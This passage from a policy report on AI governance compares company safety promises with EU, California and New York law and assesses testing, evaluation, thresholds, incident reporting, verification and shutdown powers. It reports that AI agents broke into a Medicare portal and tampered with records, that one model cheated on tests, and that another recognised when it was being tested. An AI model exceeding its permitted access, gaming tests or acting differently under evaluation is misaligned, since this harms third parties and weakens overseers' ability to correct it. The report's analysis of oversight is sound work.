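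| Publish a report on each significant model (White House, 2023) | California: publish a transparency report when releasing a new frontier model | Resemblance |
| Test models for dangers (both) | EU: evaluate systemic-risk models, including by simulated attack | Resemblance |
| Work towards sharing information on dangers (White House, 2023) | EU, California and New York: report serious incidents to authorities | Resemblance; the legal duty is far more exact |
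| Guard model files (White House, 2023) | EU: adequate cybersecurity for systemic-risk models | Resemblance |
| Stop if risks stay too high (Seoul) | EU code: proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable | Resemblance |

The clearest documented link between the companies' promises and later law is in California. Legislators wrote in SB 53 that major developers had already made published frameworks a best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. The law made the practice compulsory for the largest firms. New York took much of its final text from California's law, so it also drew indirectly on the companies' promises.

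Anthropic claims that the principles behind its policy and similar ones "helped to inform" the California and New York laws and the EU's code. The claim is plausible, but Anthropic had an interest in showing a success, and it made the claim in an announcement explaining why parts of its policy had not worked.

The European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of general-purpose models in June 2023, a month before the companies made their promises at the White House, so those promises cannot have been the origin of the EU's rules. A connection with the code of practice, published in July 2025, is more likely, because the AI Act requires officials to take "international approaches" into account in such codes. This supports the view of Velasco and Martinet's group that the early summits helped the drafters, though it doesn't prove that any particular clause came from Seoul.

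The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the Act. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### What changed when promises became duties?

Deadlines are the most obvious improvement over the voluntary texts, which are far less precise. Under the EU code, companies must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

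The laws also changed what companies write down. The Future of Life Institute found that several leading developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Anthropic has a separate document describing how it will detect and report incidents under the California and EU rules. OpenAI told the institute in its survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, but California's reporting duty applies to it regardless.

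But the definitions are narrow. California and New York list four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's files that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

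The Hugging Face intrusion may not qualify as any of them. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. Some agents tampered with records, but OpenAI could argue that this did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report an incident that alarmed the UN's scientific panel. The EU might not have required a report either, because its reporting duties apply to models that companies place on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved.

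California's law also requires a company to follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, but that it is legally unclear what counts as one. The law could reward vague drafting, because a company that promises to stop at a defined threshold risks a fine if it carries on, while one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" risks very little. The law partly makes up for this by requiring companies to publish their reasons for significant changes to a framework. Researchers had often been unable to find these reasons.

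A promise that appears only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may also be unenforceable under SB 53, because the company meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document and other public documents.

The Seoul promise to stop has fared worst. The EU code comes closest to it, since signatories may go ahead only if they judge a model's risks acceptable, but each company proposes its own criteria. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned companies from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor, and the version that takes effect in January mainly requires companies to publish frameworks and report incidents.

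## What would sufficient means of control require?

Governments calling for control over AI repeatedly name six instruments: pre-deployment testing, independent evaluation, capability thresholds, incident reporting, verification between states, and the ability to intervene or stop. Together, these would have to let someone notice a danger, judge how serious it is, and halt it in time. A gap at any point can make the rest useless. For example, OpenAI's ability to stop its agents did not prevent the Hugging Face intrusion.

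| Instrument | Who must be able to do what | What exists in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Testers find dangerous abilities before release | Company tests; government institutes, mostly with the company's consent; a legal duty in the EU | Testers struggle to find the upper limit of the strongest models |
| Independent evaluation | Outsiders examine models, records and staff, and publish what they find | Reviews by invitation; a legal power of access in the EU | Companies can edit or redact the results |
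| Capability thresholds | Someone recognises a dangerous level of ability and has to act on it | Companies' own thresholds; legal thresholds based on computing power | Outsiders rarely decide whether a model has crossed one |
| Incident reporting | Developers detect a failure and tell people who can respond | Legal duties in the EU and California, and in New York from January 2027 | Narrow definitions and slow detection |
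| Verification between states | Inspectors confirm that another country is keeping a limit | Nothing for frontier AI | States have agreed no limit to verify |
| Intervention | An operator or public authority halts a system | Company shutdown mechanisms; EU powers over models on its market | Shutdown orders cannot reach every copy |

### Testing models that outgrow the tests

When a model fails a task in a test before release, testers learn where its ability ends. If it passes nearly every task, they learn only that the limit is somewhere higher, and they cannot assure a minister that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

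METR has run into this problem with its best-known measurement, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. Experts first complete a set of timed software tasks. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how their success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon should therefore complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, although the agent may need much less time.

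*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to establish an upper limit.

GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure. METR's estimate of its time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model broke the rules of the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considered none of these figures reliable. Only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. With so few long tasks, the estimates depend more on statistical choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions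 on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

METR can add harder tasks, but humans have to complete them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an online essay, works out the cost of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt each task takes 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks. If horizons double every four months, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be followed by one with a 32-hour horizon four months later, so the new tasks might be useful only briefly.

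METR published an expanded set of tasks on 20 November, and the title of the accompanying post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, describes the problem well. Some of the new tasks require judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such results are valuable to governments because they show what models still do badly, in this case choosing what to investigate, which is a large part of research.

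Harder tasks do not solve the problem of models that recognise tests, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in 85% of AISI's runs. Testing such a model may still show what it can do, but not how it will behave outside the test.

If testers cannot establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a regulator could require the developer to apply the safeguards for a model that has it. Some harmless models would then carry expensive restrictions. But the developer would have a reason to pay for better tests, which it lacks if an inconclusive result counts as a pass.

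### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Independent evaluators need enough access to reach a conclusion and enough freedom to publish it. In late 2026, both mostly depend on the developer's permission. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR discloses these terms, but they would be unusual for a safety inspector in most industries.

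Anthropic allowed a much deeper review between 12 August and 29 October. METR saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considers that share very uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that humans still direct the work and models serve mainly as assistants.

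The unreleased models mattered to this finding. Zvi, the blogger quoted earlier on Anthropic's policy, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. Evaluators who receive a finished product shortly before launch would have had little chance of seeing the acceleration.

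However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would also give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but a poor reason to keep them from a government institute whose staff can handle secrets. Such an institute could read the full report and state publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

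Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Britain has more experienced testers but no such power. The Commission's power is easiest to use for models on the European market, and some of the internal systems that METR studied are not on it.

### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold?

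For a capability threshold to work, someone has to define a level of capability, measure whether a model has reached it, and act if it has. The laws in force avoid much of this difficulty by setting thresholds for the computing power used in training instead. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's law covers models above 10²⁶. A developer can calculate this number before training starts, and a regulator can check it. But regulators can use it only to identify which models deserve attention, since two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in what they can do.

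Companies' own thresholds are closer to the danger but leave more room for dispute. One Anthropic threshold covers a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading METR's November report that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed that threshold. METR had not been asked to settle the matter, and had stated in September that its tests were not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood, so Anthropic would judge whether it had crossed its own threshold.

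In autumn 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure that all developers could share. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower score is better. A model that gives a one-in-ten chance to each word or fragment that actually comes next has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI published its own figures, although they help competitors, and Sam Altman hoped that companies could agree on common limits.

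Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* raises serious objections. Scores depend on the test text and on how a model divides it into fragments, so companies would have to standardise both. Perplexity also measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses the later stages that teach it to reason and use tools. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, but by Lee's figures, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours between them. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of that increase.

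Perplexity could still be useful as one of several warning signs. A regulator could require a full evaluation when a model crosses any one threshold, whether for computing power, perplexity or performance on a dangerous task, and let an independent body decide from the results whether a halt is needed. Developers would then find it harder to avoid an evaluation by changing how they train.

### The Medicare portal and incident reporting

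Incident reporting needs a developer that notices its own failures and an authority that can respond. A case in Australia shows how slowly both can work. On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that someone had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days later, according to the dates in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). (In Australia it was already 19 June when the agent got in, which makes the delay 83 days.)

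For part of that time, OpenAI did not know about the breach. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show that its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, following a retrospective search through billions of test and training runs. The company then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but conceded that this response "was not good enough".

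A strict deadline would have shortened only the second delay. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 58 days after the breach. To shorten the first delay, a law would also have to require developers to monitor agents while they run. Searching afterwards is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

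The government was also slow. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Staff rated the breach's impact as "low", which was reasonable for an ordinary security flaw, since OpenAI had found no sign that the agent saw patients' records. But an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, whose specialists were most likely to see why that mattered, learned of the breach only on 19 September, nine days after the email.

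Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It now promises to tell affected parties immediately, even if it has only partial information, and told the inquiry it would welcome mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering. A good law would name one office to receive reports at any hour and pass them to cybersecurity staff and AI specialists. It would also need to define an incident more broadly than California and New York do, because their definitions might not cover the Medicare breach, which injured nobody.

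### Checking on another country

Verification between states is the least developed of the six instruments. No international agreement limits frontier AI, so inspectors would have nothing to check yet. The Call's proposed institution is still an idea for UN members to explore.

Most proposals for verification begin with computing power because it is easier to find than software. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Only a few companies can design or manufacture the best chips. States could therefore register chips as they leave the factory, use satellite images and records of power use to look for undeclared data centres, and send inspectors to the declared ones.

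Inspectors at a declared site would still need to know what the chips had been used for. In his 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (named after a DeepMind model), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would take snapshots from a sample of chips and check that the declared run would have produced them. The developer would have to explain any snapshot that matched no declared run. By sampling, inspectors could catch a large secret run without watching every chip all the time.

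The method depends on hardware that a government cannot secretly alter, even with the chips in its own buildings and years to work on them. It also requires states to account for the many chips companies have already sold, and to protect trade secrets during the checks. Engineers could make progress on these problems, but a more basic one is that computing power does not always show how quickly models are improving. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. An inspector who counted only operations would have seen fairly ordinary growth while the models' rate of improvement roughly doubled.

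A limit on computing power would therefore have to tighten over time or be combined with tests of what models can do. Monitoring could still help with narrower agreements. For example, if two governments agreed to pause the largest training runs for six months, each would mainly need to know whether the other's biggest data centres were training new models.

### How far does the comparison with the atomic agency hold?

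Støre and Stubb have both compared a future AI institution with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The comparison holds in some respects. Like AI, nuclear technology has peaceful and military uses, and the agency was founded to spread the peaceful uses while keeping countries from diverting material to military ones. Its inspectors measure material, install cameras and seals, and compare a state's records with what they find, so other states don't have to take that state's word. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and come from few places.

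But the agency has a physical quantity to count. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount that could make a bomb, and any competent laboratory can weigh plutonium. Nobody can measure a model's ability to evade oversight that way, and METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated the same test runs. A model's files, unlike plutonium, can also be copied, so an inspector could find nothing missing after a theft.

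The two also differ in whom they would inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards on all their nuclear material. It does not require this of the five recognised nuclear powers, although they have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspection. An AI agency on the same model would inspect Kenya and Norway thoroughly and largely exempt the United States and China, where the most capable models are. To be of much use, it would have to begin with those two countries.

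Arms control between Washington and Moscow may be a better precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's country. The two governments deeply distrusted each other but accepted intrusive checks because both wanted the same missiles gone. The United States and China have not yet agreed on anything comparable that they want to limit.

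The IAEA also cannot stop a determined government. It reports violations to its board, which can refer them to the UN Security Council. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while a secret weapons programme went on elsewhere. The agency later obtained wider rights of access from many states. An agency overseeing AI would have the same weakness the IAEA had in Iraq if it could inspect only the data centres a country chose to declare.

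### Who can stop a system?

Someone may need to stop a running agent, a company's training programme, or a product that millions of people already use. An engineer can stop an agent if monitoring detects the problem in time. Stopping a training programme requires the company's managers to accept the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work in 2026, though no law required it. If managers refuse, only a public authority can overrule them.

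Such authority exists in some jurisdictions. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The US government has restricted Anthropic's technology, but it has no standing procedure that sets out what evidence would justify an order, who would issue it, or what the developer would have to do before resuming. British MPs included the lack of a power to stop a dangerous system among the ten gaps they identified in November.

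Copies are the hardest problem, because no order from the Commission can delete an open-weight model from every computer that has downloaded it. Dependence is another problem, because a minister with the power to switch off a model may not dare to if hospitals cannot schedule operations without it. Public services could reduce this risk by keeping a fallback and practising with it, as they do for power cuts. Under Burnham's guardrail on human control, people should be able to step in, and these exercises would show whether they can.

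### What "before it is all too late" assumes

King Charles's warning rests on two main premises, that people cannot undo some losses of control and that instruments of control take time to build. If both are true, governments that wait for certain proof may get it too late to act on it.

The first premise is clearly true of open-weight release. It would also be true of a capable system that kept running on computers its developer could not reach, though nobody has documented a lasting case of this. The Hugging Face intrusion and the Medicare breach both ended, and investigators could study them afterwards. The premise therefore supports special caution about a few kinds of failure, but gives less reason to treat every AI incident as a step towards catastrophe.

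There is good evidence for the second. Britain's institute took about a year after its founding to run its first joint pre-release tests with the Americans. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about 18 months after legislators first passed it. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was established in July 1957. The treaty that gave it safeguards over most countries' nuclear material took effect only in 1970.

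The argument also depends on how soon the danger could arrive, and experts differ widely on this. After METR's November report, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until safety and security were much better, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Zvi thinks AI that could fully automate AI research probably won't arrive in 2027, but he warns against any plan that works only if it comes late or only if it comes early. This is sensible advice for governments, which have to decide what to do without knowing which forecast is right.

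### The arithmetic of one year

Britain's G20 summit is due at the end of November 2027, 12 months after Burnham announced his guardrails. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (2025) reports that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. If the doubling time is *d* months, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. The table applies both rates to the year before the summit, starting with a model that has a 16-hour horizon, a round figure.

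| Doubling time | Doublings in 12 months | Growth | A 16-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 8-fold | 128 hours, or about three working weeks |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3-fold | About 52 hours, or just over one working week |

By the same formula, horizons would have grown by about 30% at the slower speed and 60% at the faster one during the 84-day delay before Australia heard about the Medicare breach. Over the 18 months between New York's vote and its law taking effect, they would have grown 6-fold or 23-fold. Legislators who put a technical limit in such a law are in effect setting it for models they have not seen.

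Neither trend is certain to continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, faster than either row of the table. But it forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies are already spending a sizeable share of their computing power on the kind of training that produced the recent gains.

Even if the trend continues, the horizon measures something narrower than danger. A horizon eight times as long does not make a model eight times as intelligent or as likely to escape control. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that test scores may show which of two models is better without showing how many times better it is. The horizon also does not measure what a model tends to do unprompted.

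A model that succeeds half the time is not reliable either. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that horizons are much shorter if the standard is 80% success, and that the tasks cover only software development. His point about reliability matters a great deal to a company that wants to replace an employee, but it is less reassuring about attacks, because an agent that fails half the time can often try again.

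Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph* that programs score the answers automatically, that agents don't have to deal with other people or agents, and that METR's human times come from a small, unrepresentative group. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and cautions that other fields may not have sped up as much.

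The most important evidence against extrapolating comes from internal data that OpenAI and Google released. Using this data, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that the tasks their models can complete in real research are much shorter than the benchmarks imply. It also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so Naam could not check its models the same way.

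Naam's finding and METR's report that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast measure different things, so they may not conflict. METR used an index of benchmark scores, and it acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might overstate the real improvement. It also noted that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. A government should therefore not plan as though an 8-fold increase were certain, but it cannot safely assume the slower trend either, because the evidence for faster progress comes from models that the public has not seen.

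### The case for waiting

David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma gives both supporters and opponents of early regulation a serious argument.

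Governments that act early may guard against the wrong danger. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 now looks primitive. If legislators had written a law in response to GPT-2, they might have spent years regulating fake news articles while AI agents learned to use computers. Early rules can also favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers, and delay products that would help people. A rule is also hard to remove once officials and consultants have built careers on it, even when it does no good.

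Some of the instruments have become outdated. A law requiring Anthropic's early tests of biological knowledge would have made companies keep running them after they stopped being informative. However, the GPT-2 precedent is weaker than it was, because governments in 2019 had only a company's guess about future misuse, while those in 2026 have investigators' reports on what agents did at Hugging Face and in Australia. They know more about the harm than Collingridge's dilemma assumes for an early stage, although they still cannot say how severe it might become.

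Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct later. By that standard, governments have little reason to delay reporting duties, a legal right of access for evaluators, and a clear procedure for ordering a halt. All three help people learn about the technology, and a parliament can amend or repeal them if the danger turns out to be small. They would be useful whether horizons grow 3-fold or 8-fold in the coming year.

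Strict licensing and fixed limits on training need more care because mistakes would do more harm. A legislature could give them an expiry date and let a technical body update the thresholds in the meantime. A pause is easy to reverse in theory, but a country that pauses alone may fall behind permanently, so the case for a pause depends heavily on whether rivals would also stop and whether anyone could verify that they had.

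The same standard applies to developers. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can add safeguards later or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it gives up both options. Governments therefore have more reason to demand thorough testing before an open-weight release than before a release the developer can reverse, even when the models are equally capable.
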